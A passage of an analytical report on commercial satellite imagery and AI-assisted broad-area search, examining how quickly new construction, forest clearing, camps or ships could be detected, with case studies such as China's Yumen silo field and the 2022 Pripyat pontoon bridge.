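No customer can command the combined fleet either, because its satellites belong to American, European, Chinese, Russian and other owners, including some governments. The nearest working equivalent is a much smaller "virtual constellation" sold by Vantor, which adds Satellogic's cameras and Umbra's radars to its own satellites. Vantor's Cortex software also lets governments connect their own satellites.

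### Koller's GEOINT singularity, premise by premise

Koller described the GEOINT singularity, in which everyone would have real-time intelligence, as a hypothetical concept that the world might approach but not reach. He based his case for the trend on three premises.

Koller's first prediction was that satellites would watch continuously. He observed that the race for sharper pictures had slowed and that companies were competing instead on revisit and new kinds of sensor, which still describes the industry well. His examples have held up poorly. EarthNow, an American company, planned about 500 satellites with live video of almost anywhere, and the Polish company SatRevolution planned 82, with "realtime" capability by 2026. No company today sells live video of any place a customer chooses. EarthNow's 500 satellites would have been roughly enough to keep one within view of any place at any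 time, but each could film only one scene at a time. If each scene had covered 2.5 square kilometres, as a SkySat video does, all 500 would have filmed less than 0.001% of the land at once.

The second premise was that artificial intelligence would examine the pictures. Koller quoted Robert Cardillo, a former director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who expected in 2017 that without AI the agency would need 8 million analysts in 20 years. If an analyst spends one minute on each square kilometre in an eight-hour day, examining Vantor's daily output at 30 cm would take about 7,300 people. Examining hourly images of all land would take 7.5 million, so Cardillo's figure is about right for true persistent imaging. AI therefore has to be able to examine the images long before the fleets reach their full size.

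Koller's third premise, that broadband would carry the results to anyone with a phone, is the least doubtful. He counted on 5G and on the large fleets of communication satellites OneWeb and SpaceX were then planning. Vantor can already deliver a picture 15 minutes after taking it, and who receives one now depends mostly on commercial factors.

Koller listed high prices and weak demand among the reasons the singularity might never come. At Planet's price of $300 for the smallest tasking order, a member of the public who wanted one site photographed every day would pay about $110,000 a year. A single picture of all land at the same rate of $12 per square kilometre would cost $1.8 billion, if anyone had the capacity to take it. Koller imagined that people would use satellites to find an empty parking space. A 30 cm image is sharp enough to show one clearly, but satellites don't return often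 enough to show whether it is still empty.

Charities may widen access a little. Mike Wall (2026), in *Nonprofit Common Space will launch 1st 'humanitarian satellite' in 2027*, reports that the non-profit Common Space has chosen Satellogic to build the first satellite in its planned humanitarian fleet.

More modest forecasts have proved more accurate. NDU Press (2020) expected large fleets of small satellites to provide frequent images of "much of the Earth's surface". *US Wargame Highlights Role of Commercial Space Imagery in Military Conflicts* quotes an American think tank, the CSBA, which predicted "near-continuous surveillance of important regions" by commercial satellites. Vantor's 15 looks a day come close to that in daylight. According to the Potomac Officers Club, the NRO has pursued the same aim since 2024 with many smaller satellites of its own. A government may therefore have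 better coverage than any company sells.

### Decoys, disguise and false images

Koller wrote mainly for the armed forces and advised them to get better at hiding. He argued that American rules can restrain only American companies, so a soldier who relies on them is still exposed to foreign satellites. He treated the risk of detection as the chance that an activity and an observation coincide. A force can reduce that risk by working at night or under cloud, making things smaller, exploiting the delay before a picture arrives, or imitating something innocent. He also mentioned jamming satellites and shining lasers into their sensors, but only for extreme situations.

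More frequent looks make it harder to work unseen between them. If looks came at random every six hours on average, a half-hour job would escape notice 92% of the time. The figure would fall to 78% with a look every two hours and 14% with one every 15 minutes. Real passes are not random, and because anyone can look up the orbits of commercial satellites, a careful person can wait for a gap. But they cannot easily remove a track or a new foundation before the next pass.

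Decoys give the watcher something false to find. According to the history that Morić quotes, the Soviets made their air force look larger in the mid-1950s by flying the same aircraft past twice at an air show. Scientific American reports that Russia and Ukraine have more recently used inflatable and wooden tanks, and that Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers onto runways.

A bomber painted on a runway could fool an analyst or a program that had only one picture, taken from straight above. But it has no height, so it casts no shadow and looks flat from the side, and a radar image would show bare runway where a metal aircraft should appear bright. An inflatable tank is a better decoy because it casts a shadow, but it leaves no tracks and may sit in the same spot for weeks. Morić therefore counts repeated views from several angles and in several wavelengths among the best tools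 for finding hidden launchers. Those extra views use up satellite capacity, and if there are five decoys for every real launcher, the watcher has six objects to check instead of one. Morić describes this as a way to overwhelm the satellites.

When satellites are used to search for unknown sites, decoys are a smaller problem than disguise, because a decoy draws attention that someone building in secret wants to avoid. A laboratory in an ordinary farm shed may appear in every Dove image and in a 30 cm image, but no increase in capacity would reveal what is inside.

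People can also use AI to alter a real satellite image or invent one. This is a greater danger to someone who sees the image on social media than to a customer who downloads it from the operator, because a forger would have to break into the operator's systems to deceive the customer. Frequent coverage by several companies also makes forgeries easier to expose. Analysts can compare a fake image of a new airbase with Dove images from the days before and after, and with any that Vantor or a Chinese operator has taken. A fake image of ten lorries on a desert road is harder to expose, because the Doves cannot show lorries clearly and there may be no other image of that road from that week. The check also fails for a time if an operator withholds its images, as Planet did for 14 days with parts of the Middle East in 2026.

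## From images to detection: finding activity nobody was looking for

A satellite can photograph a building site every day without anyone learning that the site exists. A person or a program can check a known suspect site in a minute or so by opening the latest picture. Finding an unknown site requires a broad-area search, which means examining a whole region and rejecting almost all of it. A near-continuous watch requires searching all land this way without stopping.

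A search is easiest when the target has a known shape. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020) describes how Marcum and colleagues looked for anti-aircraft missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, using images with 1 m pixels. Their neural network narrowed the search to some 2,100 candidate locations, covering about 135 square kilometres in total. Reviewing the candidates took about 42 minutes, or just over a second each. A search by eye alone would have taken 81 times as long, nearly 57 hours.

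If candidates were equally common everywhere, about 145 people could review those for all the world's land in one working day. But the network was trained on missile sites, so it could find only other missile sites. It also needed 1 m images, which no company takes of all land every day.

### The missile silos near Yumen

The best-known find in daily satellite images is a field of 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen, in the Chinese province of Gansu. Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, found it in images from Planet's Dove satellites. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) put its area at 700 square miles (about 1,800 square kilometres), with about 3 km between neighbouring silos. The US Department of Defense had estimated a year earlier that China had around 100 intercontinental missiles in all.

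Construction of the silos began in March 2020, but most of it took place after February 2021. The public learned of them at the end of June 2021, more than 15 months after work started. American intelligence agencies may have known sooner, so the delay applies only to what people could learn from commercial images.

Eveleth identified the silos by the large shelters built over each hole. Analysts already knew this type of shelter from Jilantai, a missile training area where parts of a silo lay in the open beside one. The shelters were still recognisable at 3 m per pixel, and the Doves had photographed the whole desert without anyone requesting the images. A single high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles, so showing the field would have taken at least 24 of them, each containing eight or nine silos at most.

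Lewis and Eveleth conclude that the find would have been impossible without frequent images of wide areas. The wide coverage probably mattered more than the frequency. Work at Yumen went on for over a year, so one clear image a month would have shown the same shelters, and daily images mainly helped to date the stages of construction. There were also enough sharp cameras. The field covers about 0.05% of the area that Vantor can photograph in a day at 30 cm, but nobody outside government is known to have had a reason to point one there.

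The silos went unnoticed in the daily images until a person who knew what the shelters looked like searched that stretch of desert. At the fleet's typical rate in those years, the Doves would have taken nearly 400 pictures of each silo's site between March 2020 and the end of June 2021. Even after the site was found, Lewis and Eveleth at first said that construction had begun after February 2021. They corrected this when a closer look at older images showed that they had missed up to 11 months of earlier activity.

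A second field was found much sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* (2021) reports that one of its researchers, Matt Korda, spotted it near Hami, 380 km north-west of Yumen. Work began there in early March 2021, and the New York Times published the discovery on 26 July, less than five months later. Builders had put shelters over only 14 silos and cleared ground for another 19, out of a likely total of about 110.

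The satellites were much the same in both cases, but by July analysts knew that China was building silos in grids in its western deserts, under a familiar type of shelter. That knowledge is the most likely reason for the shorter delay, though two cases are too few to prove it. Both delays were still far longer than a few days, even though a field of 120 silos is an unusually large and regular target.

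### The SMART programme

In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set out to automate this kind of search through its Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique programme. On the programme's page, *SMART*, IARPA promises global alerts for changes of interest and even "erasing strategic surprise". IARPA also quotes the programme's manager, Jack Cooper, who was more cautious. He said automated search of massive areas "won't ever be perfect" but could free analysts to study the most important cases.

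Kitware, one of the companies that took part, reports in its *GeoWATCH Overview* that five teams wrote programs to search eight years of images covering areas of around 1,000 square kilometres. The first test was heavy construction, which *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) defines as sites larger than 8,000 square metres for buildings such as factories, shops, schools and blocks of flats. The definition excludes detached houses, roads, solar farms and land cleared but not built on. A program would therefore lose marks for flagging a freshly cleared field, even though a system meant to find any new human activity should flag it.

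To score the programs, the organisers needed to know where construction had taken place. Official databases were often incomplete or unavailable, so annotators searched years of Google Earth images by eye. They labelled sites in 25 regions covering more than 4,600 square kilometres, or about 0.003% of the world's land. Goldberg and colleagues describe the work as tedious and costly. If a program found a site that the annotators had missed, it would count as a false alarm, so the scores may slightly understate the programs' accuracy.

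### How GeoWATCH searches

Kitware's program, GeoWATCH, works in two stages. It searches a whole region at 10 m per pixel, then examines the candidates at 2 m. Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, give the steps:

1. The program collects almost eight years of images of the region from Landsat, Sentinel-2 and the WorldView satellites.
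2. For each year and each type of satellite, it merges all the images into one by taking the median value of every pixel. A cloud that covers a pixel in only a few of the images has almost no effect on the median, so it disappears.
3. A neural network scores every pixel of the yearly images for how much it looks like construction. The network also receives a separate set of measurements that describe how each pixel has changed in the Landsat and Sentinel-2 records.
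4. The program takes each pixel's highest score in any year and draws an outline around every group of pixels that scored above 0.375. It throws away outlines smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres.
5. It averages the scores inside each outline year by year. The years that score at least 0.3 give the candidate a provisional start and end.
6. For each candidate, the program gathers all available WorldView images and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image from each month, and examines them at 2 m per pixel. It redraws the outline, labels each date as site preparation or active construction, and rejects candidates that score below 0.3 or show neither phase.

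The size limit removes many false detections, because a stray bright roof or patch of shadow rarely covers 7,200 square metres (72 pixels at 10 m resolution). It also removes small sites. A hut of 20 square metres is 1/360 of the minimum size, and even a clearing 80 m by 80 m is too small.

Merging a year's images has a similar drawback. Taking the median removes whatever appears in fewer than half of the images, whether it is a cloud or a building site. If builders clear a site in October, it appears in only about a quarter of that year's images, so it would not show up in a merged image until the following year's. This delay does not matter for a study of past construction, but it rules out detecting anything within days.

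### How accurate the search is

SMART's main score for search is F1, which combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of a program's detections that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of real sites that it finds. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In *WATCH*, Greenwell, Crall and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of Kitware's program, which performed only the wide search, using free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. Its average F1 over 17 regions was 43.1%. A program could get about that score by finding 43% of the sites and being right in 43% of its detections, or by finding 80% of the sites and being right in 30%. The best version reached 48.2% on the test set.

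F1 varied widely around the average, from zero in the Peruvian region to 71% in Bahrain. F1 counts detections regardless of their size, so SMART also measures how much ground the false ones cover. On average they covered 2.5% of the area searched, but in Bahrain they covered 11.5%, the worst result of all 17 regions, even though Bahrain had the best F1.

The program scored 37.6% with Landsat alone, at 30 m per pixel, and 34.0% with Sentinel-2 alone, despite its sharper 10 m pixels. The Sentinel-2 score was probably lower because its record covers fewer years of the test. With images from both, the program scored 43.2%.

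Simple accuracy would have been a misleading measure. Greenwell and colleagues also ran their program on pairs of city images from another collection, without retraining it. It labelled 95% of the pixels correctly, yet its F1 was 8%. Nearly all the pixels were unchanged, so a program that never reported a change would have been about as accurate.

Software can do better than these results. The network has only 2 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026, and its developers trained it on a single graphics card. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) reports that the team exceeded its targets for detecting construction in the programme's second phase, but it does not give the targets.

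The scores also leave out the delay in detection. SMART measures date errors as the average gap between the true and estimated start of each phase, but neither of Kitware's two papers reports this figure. The design of the network in *WATCH* also limits how soon it can detect a change, because it judged each moment from 11 images spread over the three years before and the three years after. A program that watches for new activity has only the images from before the change, plus one or two from after it. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, when they listed processing small batches of new images as they arrive among the programme's next aims. They also planned a test on short-lived activities, and the teams went on to look for events such as Burning Man, a festival held in a temporary city in the Nevada desert.

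### From SMART to the models of 2025 and 2026

Kitware (2024) announced the third and last phase, which began in 2024 and aimed to hand the software over to government and commercial users. BlackSky, which built the computing system that all the teams used, said in January 2024 that its programs were analysing more than 30 million square kilometres a month for other government searches. That is 20% of the Earth's land, not 20% of its surface as the company said, and at that rate one pass over all land takes five months. BlackSky also counted more than two million observations of change at over 120,000 sites in five years of old images, and claimed "a high degree of accuracy" without giving a figure.

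BlackSky's own construction detector operates in conditions closer to real use than most research programs do, because it receives only a region and a time period and has to find its own images and cope with cloud and sensor faults. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) shows, with examples but no scores, that the detector can outline sites from the first clearing of the land onwards. SMART's organisers published their evaluation in the SPIE conference volume *Geospatial Informatics XV* (2025), and anyone can train a program on the labels in the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab's *IARPA SMART Public Dataset* (2025).

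Other models have improved the comparison of images over time. *OPTIMUS* (Yu, 2025) reports an F1 of 76% for a model that looks for lasting change in a series of satellite images. The model did best when it considered three images together. Its score fell to about 70% with one image at a time, because a single odd image could mislead it, and to 69% with five, because the images in the group varied too much. The 76% is not directly comparable with Kitware's 43%, since the two come from different tests and F1 depends heavily on how common real changes are in the test images.

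Some of the most useful results come from checking known sites. *WATCH* (Tadesse, 2026), which is unrelated to Kitware's project of the same name, uses merged Dove images with 4.7 m pixels to date disturbance at archaeological sites to the month. Looters can strip a site in far less than a month, but heritage officials who learn of damage within weeks can still protect what remains. Because the locations are known in advance, the program doesn't have to search for the sites, which is the hardest part of the problem.

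Language models may help to explain what a detector has found. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) turns SMART's labels into 65,511 questions about single images, such as what type of construction a picture shows and which phase it has reached, and about 2.3 million examples that ask a model to compare two dates. The researchers have built a system to train a model on these questions but give no final results. Each picture is centred on a known construction site, so the model would learn to interpret detections rather than make them.

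### Alerts for felled forest

Broad-area search already works routinely in tropical forests. Wageningen University in the Netherlands developed the RADD alerts, which use free radar images from Sentinel-1 and are published on the website Global Forest Watch. The program compares the radar echo from each 10 m pixel of forest with that pixel's normal echo. It issues a provisional alert when the echo changes enough, and confirms the alert only if further images within 90 days support it.

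The developers reported in 2021 that about 98% of the confirmed alerts in the Congo Basin were correct, and that these alerts caught about 95% of disturbances of at least 0.2 hectares. These scores are far better than those for construction, even though the sites are much smaller and the skies are among the cloudiest on Earth.

This method suits forest because forest looks much the same all year, and a felled patch looks different for months. The program also starts from a map of forest and ignores everything else, so it needs no rule for whether a ploughed field matters. If the same method were used on farmland, every harvest would trigger an alert.

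The alerts are still too slow for a near-continuous watch. Sentinel-1 may take up to 12 days to image a new clearing, and confirmation takes at least one more pass. A one-hectare clearing may therefore appear on the map as a provisional alert within a week or two, and as a confirmed one after two to four weeks or longer. Optical alerts can be faster in the dry season, but cloud often delays them for much of the rest of the year.

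### False alarms from 15 billion tiles

Searching all land every day would produce many false alarms even if the detection program were rarely wrong, a problem that tests on single cities barely reveal. The world's land contains about 15 billion tiles of one hectare. If a program compared each tile with its own past every day and wrongly reported a change in only one unchanged tile out of a million, it would still raise about 15,000 false alarms a day.

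The number of real events is hard to estimate, but SMART's labels give a rough upper limit. Besides the detailed labels, the organisers produced simpler ones for more than 28,500 sites in regions totalling 183,000 square kilometres. If these cover the same seven and a half years or so as the detailed labels, about ten new sites appeared there each day. The same density over all land would give around 8,000 a day. The real number must be much lower, because the organisers chose regions where people build a lot, and most land is forest, desert, pasture or ice.

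The table assumes 1,000 real new sites a day and a program that detects half of them. Both numbers are guesses, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| False alarms per tile per day | False alarms a day | Real detections a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 149,000 | 500 | 0.3% |
| 1 in a million | 15,000 | 500 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 500 | 25% |

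So even a program that correctly classifies 999,999 of every million unchanged tiles would be wrong in about 97% of its alarms. The share of correct alarms is much higher in a city, where building sites are common, than in a desert, where hardly anyone builds. If 43% of a program's detections are correct and real sites then become 100 times rarer, with the same number of false alarms per square kilometre, less than 1% of its detections will be correct.

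Kitware's results suggest roughly how close existing software comes to these rates. The program's false detections covered 2.5% of the ground after a search of about 2,800 days of images. Spread evenly over those days, that is about one hectare in 112,000 per day, close to the worst row of the table. There would be fewer alarms than hectares, because one false detection usually covers several hectares, and empty land probably causes fewer errors than a growing city does. But the program also used years of images taken after each event, which a daily watch would not have.

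Many alarms would also be correct but useless. Farmers harvest and plough, rivers flood, snow melts, and each of these changes far more than one tile in a million on an ordinary day. A detector therefore has to identify the type of change, as SMART's programs try to do with construction. A narrower definition of the target produces fewer alarms but makes the detector more likely to miss an activity that nobody has thought to describe.

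### Sending a sharper camera to check

The usual way to handle false alarms is tip-and-cue. After the find at Yumen, Lewis and Eveleth began working with Planet to choose areas for daily SkySat images, so they supplied the tips and the tasked satellites followed up. In an automatic system, a program would examine the Doves' daily images and order a sharp picture of every suspicious tile.

Vantor can image 3.5 million square kilometres a day at 30 cm, or about 35,000 frames of 10 by 10 km. With one false alarm per million tiles, checking the 15,000 daily alarms would take 43% of those frames if each alarm needed its own, which looks feasible. With one per 100,000, there would be 149,000 alarms a day, and the backlog would grow by about 114,000 a day.

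Alarms that fall close together can share a frame, which helps if a single flood or harvest has set off hundreds of them. Sharing makes little difference if the alarms are scattered at random. The Earth's land divides into about 1.5 million frames, so 149,000 scattered alarms would fall in about 143,000 different ones.

The figure of 35,000 frames is also too high for scattered targets. To take that many, each of Vantor's seven sharpest satellites would need about 330 frames per orbit. Each satellite passes over daylit land for roughly 14 minutes per orbit, which leaves two and a half seconds per frame. That is possible when the satellite sweeps along one continuous strip, but turning to a separate target takes longer. At ten seconds each, the seven satellites could photograph only about 9,000 scattered targets a day, too few to check the false alarms even at a rate of one per million tiles.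 Vantor would also have to turn away all its other customers.

Checking 15,000 alarms a day would also be expensive. At Planet's minimum of $300 for a tasked picture, it would cost $4.5 million a day, or about $1.6 billion a year. At one false alarm per 100,000 tiles, the checks would cost ten times as much.

Examining the pictures is the easier part. At one minute per alarm, 15,000 alarms would occupy about 31 people in eight-hour shifts, and 149,000 would occupy about 310. An intelligence agency could employ that many, and AI systems could do much of the work. Better software would help most by rejecting alarms before anyone orders a sharp picture. It could check the tile's history in the Dove archive, compare the change with the local farming calendar, or check free radar images from the same week. Analysts do this for individual suspicious sites, but they don't have time to do it for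 15,000.

The cheapest check is to wait for the next Dove image, but many mistakes repeat from one day to the next. The shadow of a passing cloud will have gone, but a ploughed field will still look different from last month's crop. If a second image removed nine false alarms out of ten, the worldwide total would fall from 149,000 a day to about 15,000. If mistakes on different days were independent, it would fall to one or two a day, because an error rate of one in 100,000 for a single image would become one in 10 billion for two in a row. The wait for another usable view can be long in cloudy regions.

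None of this helps with objects too small to cause an alarm, such as a hut. A program could in principle flag every change of a pixel or two, but a complete Dove image of the Earth's land has 11 trillion pixels, so an error in one pixel per million would give 11 million false alarms a day. That is about seven in every 10 by 10 km frame, so the sharper satellites would have to photograph almost all land every day to check them, which is far beyond their capacity.

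## How soon new activity would be noticed: worked cases

The delay between the start of an activity and someone noticing it is the sum of five waits:

D = T + V + L + F + C

- T is the time until the activity leaves a mark that a satellite can see.
- V is the wait for a usable view of that mark.
- L is the latency, from taking the image to its reaching a user.
- F is the time until a person or program flags the change.
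- C is the time it takes to confirm that the change is real and that people caused it.

How soon new activity is noticed depends mostly on the longest wait. Cutting the wait for a view from two days to one makes no practical difference if nobody looks at the pictures for a year. Confirmation usually needs another picture, which adds a second wait for a view and more latency, so cloudy skies delay a finding at least twice.

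### From the satellite to the user

Vantor's 15-minute latency is a best case. A reseller's help page, *How Long Does It Take To Receive An Image?*, gives a delivery time of 24 to 48 hours for archive orders from the same satellites.

Planet releases its Dove images in stages. According to Planet's documentation, some images first appear as a rough preview four to six hours before the standard version, and the finalized version follows 12 to 24 hours after the standard one. Planet does not measure these intervals from capture. On the total delay after capture, Ackerman (2024), in *What Is Expected Total Time From Capture to Availability for PSScene Imagery?*, says only that Planet aims to provide images within a day.

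A program that compares images from different days works best with pictures corrected for haze and lighting, which take longer to arrive. Planet's surface reflectance images typically come 8 to 12 hours after the uncorrected ones. Planet says in a product notice that the four-colour version of its analysis-ready images usually arrives early the next morning, and a five-colour version after about 43 hours. It is therefore fair to assume a delay of one to two days for an automatic search.

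Company rules and governments can delay access to images much longer. Planet makes users of its basic education and research accounts wait 30 days for Dove images. During the 2026 war in the Persian Gulf, American companies withheld images of the region at their government's request. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, describes how the Washington Post worked around this by taking 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checking 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images.

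In July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to a Russian-language news report, Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). The oldest were by then nearly 17 weeks old. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and that Planet had restored only part of the access by November. Will Marshall, Planet's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that almost all its critical clients in the region still got their images straight away but could not publish them. An army could therefore receive an image within a day, months before a newspaper could get it.

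### The bridge over the Pripyat

In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, a military pontoon bridge appeared on the Pripyat River in Belarus, about 4 km from the Ukrainian border. Its discovery is one of the best-documented cases of satellite imagery revealing new activity within days.

The War Zone's *Bridge Appears In Chernobyl Exclusion Zone* (2022) uses Planet's archive to date the bridge's construction. An image from 8 January showed no sign of work. Cloud then covered the site for 36 days, until an image from 13 February showed cleared ground on both banks. Soldiers laid the span between 14 and 15 February, and Planet's images of it were on social media on the 15th.

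Those pictures were too coarse to show what kind of bridge it was. A sharper Maxar image, released on the 16th, showed it was a Soviet-designed PMP pontoon bridge. Axios' *Satellite images show new military bridge near Ukraine amid Russian buildup* (2022) dates the Maxar image to the 16th, while a journalist's post quoted in International Business Times' *Satellite Images Prove Russia Built Pontoon Bridge Across Pripyat River* (2022) dates it to the 15th. Either way, the five waits together took about two days for the span. For the cleared ground they took at least two days and possibly more than five weeks, since the work could have begun at any time after 8 January.

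Accounts differ on who found the bridge. Marshall says "we found this bridge", but EMPR's *Pontoon bridge constructed across the Pripyat River in Belarus* (2022), published at the time, credits independent analysts on Twitter. IntelDoge posted images of the work on the banks, and ameliairheart posted imagery of the bridge itself and named Planet as the source. Planet's staff may have spotted it too, but the public learned of it from volunteers searching Planet's pictures.

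These volunteers had good reason to search there. Russia had been massing troops in Belarus for weeks, and on 12 February the Belarusian defence ministry announced that Russian infantry would practise crossing the Pripyat. The announcement narrowed the search to one river, although the bridge stood outside the published exercise areas. The case is therefore strong evidence of how soon new activity would be noticed in places already under scrutiny, but only weak evidence for other places.

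The weather also helped in spotting the bridge. The bridge was no longer visible by 18 February, according to USM's *Pontoon bridge near the border of Ukraine with Belarus disappeared* (2022), and a radar image from the 16th suggested that it might already have gone. With usable views on 37% of days, as at Yokohama, the Doves would have about a 40% chance of missing a bridge that stood for two days. In darkness on the evening of 24 February, the first day of the invasion, one of Capella's radar satellites imaged a pontoon bridge back on the river with vehicles crossing it, according to Charter 97's *Occupiers Built New Bridge Over Prypiats To Attack Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*.

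### Estimates for three kinds of building and clearing

The table applies the sum to three cases in which people change the ground. Figures are in days unless otherwise noted. The times for a mark to appear are assumptions, and the other figures are explained below.

| Case | Mark (T) | View (V) | Latency (L) | Flag (F) | Confirm (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert construction, with a program searching | 2–10 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 2–5 | 6–21 |
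| Desert construction, with nobody searching | 2–10 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 5–15 months | 2–5 | 5–15 months |
| Rainforest clearing, with radar alerts | 2–7 | 0–12 | 1 | 0–1 | 13–25 | 16–46 |
| Antarctic buildings in winter, Doves only | 2–10 | up to 167 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 2–5 | up to 185 |

### Large construction in a desert

Suppose a company starts to build a 10-hectare plant in the Sahara. The finished site would cover about 7,300 Dove pixels, but freshly scraped sand can look much like the sand around it, so the first clear sign of construction may take several days to appear.

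Cloud is a minor problem. *Assessing global Sentinel-2 coverage dynamics and data availability* found that in 2017 most passes over large parts of Africa and the Near East produced images with less than 10% cloud. The table assumes a 70% chance of a usable view each day, which gives an average wait of 1.4 days and a 95% chance of a view within three days.

Most of the total delay comes from the time taken to flag a change. A program that examined every new image of this desert could raise an alarm two to six days after the first visible mark, and a second Dove image or a sharper one would confirm it within another two to five days. Without such a program, the best guide to the delay is the Chinese silo fields, which took just under 5 months at Hami and more than 15 months at Yumen to become public.

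The delay depends on whether anyone searches the images. More satellites would save a day or two at most, and sharper ones would mainly help with confirmation. The nearest thing to a free worldwide search is DIST-ALERT, described in Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*. It gets images of all land every two to four days at 30 m per pixel and raises an alert when a pixel has lost more than 30% of its vegetation cover compared with the same season in the previous three years. It does not help here because bare desert has no vegetation to lose.

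### A clearing and a camp in cloudy rainforest

In this case, a dozen people with chainsaws clear a hectare of forest in a few days and live beside it under tarpaulins.

Cloud may delay a clear image for weeks. *BUDD* (2020) counted 22,623 Sentinel-2 images of the Brazilian state of Amazonas in 2019, of which 3,610, or 16%, had less than 10% cloud. If a Dove had the same 16% chance of a clear view every day, the average wait would be six days, and it would take 18 days to be 95% sure of one.

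Real waits are longer because cloudy days cluster. In *Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics*, Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues (2023) combined five years of Landsat and Sentinel-2 images and calculated each place's longest gap between clear views in a year. In 2021 the median place had 49 clear views. If 49 views were scattered at random through the year, the longest gap would be about a month. On the main deforestation fronts, the longest gap averaged about 100 days in Asia and 120 in Oceania. Daily Dove passes would catch some of the brief breaks in the cloud that these satellites missed, but not enough to guarantee a view within days.

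Radar removes most of this wait, so the table uses the RADD alerts. Wageningen University & Research's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert* gives 0.1 hectares as the smallest disturbance that can trigger an alert. Confirming an alert takes about three Sentinel-1 images, 6 to 12 days apart, so it adds another 13 to 25 days, the largest part of the total.

Doblas Prieto, Lima and colleagues, in *Inter-comparison of optical and SAR-based forest disturbance warning systems in the Amazon*, compared the dates of confirmed alerts in 2020 from several radar systems and from GLAD-S2, which uses optical images from Sentinel-2. The radar system RADD was 41 days faster than GLAD-S2 on the border of French Guiana and Suriname, where cloud is heaviest, but 32 days slower in Calha Norte, in northern Brazil.

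They attribute the slow result to thinner cloud, which favours cameras, but they also describe the area's cloud cover as high. Another likely cause is the way people clear land there. Felled trees left on the ground return a radar echo much like that of standing forest, so this kind of radar may not detect the clearing until someone burns or removes them. The example image from Calha Norte shows such a patch, cut but not burnt. If the people in this case leave their felled trees to dry, the total of 16 to 46 days could grow by several weeks.

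Smaller clearings are easier to miss. Of 87 test points in clearings under 0.25 hectares, RADD detected 61 and GLAD-S2 detected 50. Together they would have detected 75. A few tarpaulins cover much less than 0.1 hectares, so the alert would be for the clearing, not the camp. RADD also does not distinguish a felled patch from a landslide or trees blown down by a storm. Confirming that people live there would require a sharp picture through a gap in the cloud, or a visit.

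Adding radar satellites would shorten the delay much more than adding optical satellites, which would help only a little. If radar satellites imaged the forest every day, collecting three images would take two or three days, and the total delay could fall below two weeks. However, errors on successive days would be more alike, because wet ground changes the radar echo for days at a time.

Combining several alert systems also brought alerts in the Amazon basin forward by nine days on average in 2021, Global Forest Watch found. In *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection*, Seint, Chhatkuli and Atwood (2026) tried raising an alarm only after a change appeared in several consecutive images. This removed random errors, but also the faint, gradual signal of loggers taking out a few trees at a time, so they dropped the rule.

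### A dozen people in existing buildings or under trees

If a dozen people move into an empty farmhouse, the outside of the building may not change. The first term in the sum then has no upper limit, and the other four never begin. An extra car in the yard would be visible at 30 cm resolution, but cars come and go at farmhouses everywhere, and a program that flagged each one would send its users too many correct but useless alarms.

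A small camp under an unbroken canopy gives much the same result, because the canopy hides it from both cameras and commercial radars. If its twelve occupants stay for months, they may eventually cut a garden or wear a path. The time to notice them is then the same sum as for the rainforest clearing, except that the first term is months instead of days.

More frequent passes would only produce more pictures of the same roof. Sharper images would help slightly, by showing things left outdoors. Better analysis cannot recover what the images do not show. Anyone who finds such a group will learn of it from another source, such as a witness or a telephone record, and might then use a satellite picture to check the address.

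### A ship in mid-ocean

A missed picture of a building site delays detection by a day, because the site will still be there tomorrow. A ship is visible as soon as it arrives, but if it leaves before the next picture, later pictures won't show that it was there.

Planet's daily fleet of Doves would not spot a ship on the open ocean because, as Machado confirms, Planet does not image the oceans with them. Radio satellites can easily find a ship that broadcasts its position or just keeps its navigation radar on.

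A ship that is not broadcasting its position and was last seen 24 hours ago could, at 15 knots (28 km/h), be anywhere within 667 km, an area of 1.4 million square kilometres. Photographing that area once at 30 cm would take 40% of Vantor's daily capacity, and cloud covers about 70% of the ocean at any moment. Radar suits the task better because it works through cloud. ICEYE's widest mode would cover the area in 14 strips, each 100 km across, and MDA's new satellite, with a swath of up to 700 km, could do it in two.

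More wide-swath radar satellites would therefore shorten the delay most. Sharper images would not help to find the ship, since a 200 m hull is already 13 pixels long at 15 m resolution. Software would still have to compare every bright dot with the reported positions of known ships to find the one that matches none.

Finding a ship with its transponder off is far easier in port than in mid-ocean, because investigators can watch a known quay. Bellingcat's *Grain Trail* (2023) used Planet's images, radar and social media posts to study the Avlita grain terminal in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. It identified at least 179 days in the first 12 months of the full-scale invasion on which ships were there with their transponders apparently off. Even so, Bellingcat did not publish the study until May 2023, more than a year after the invasion began.

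### A polar station in winter

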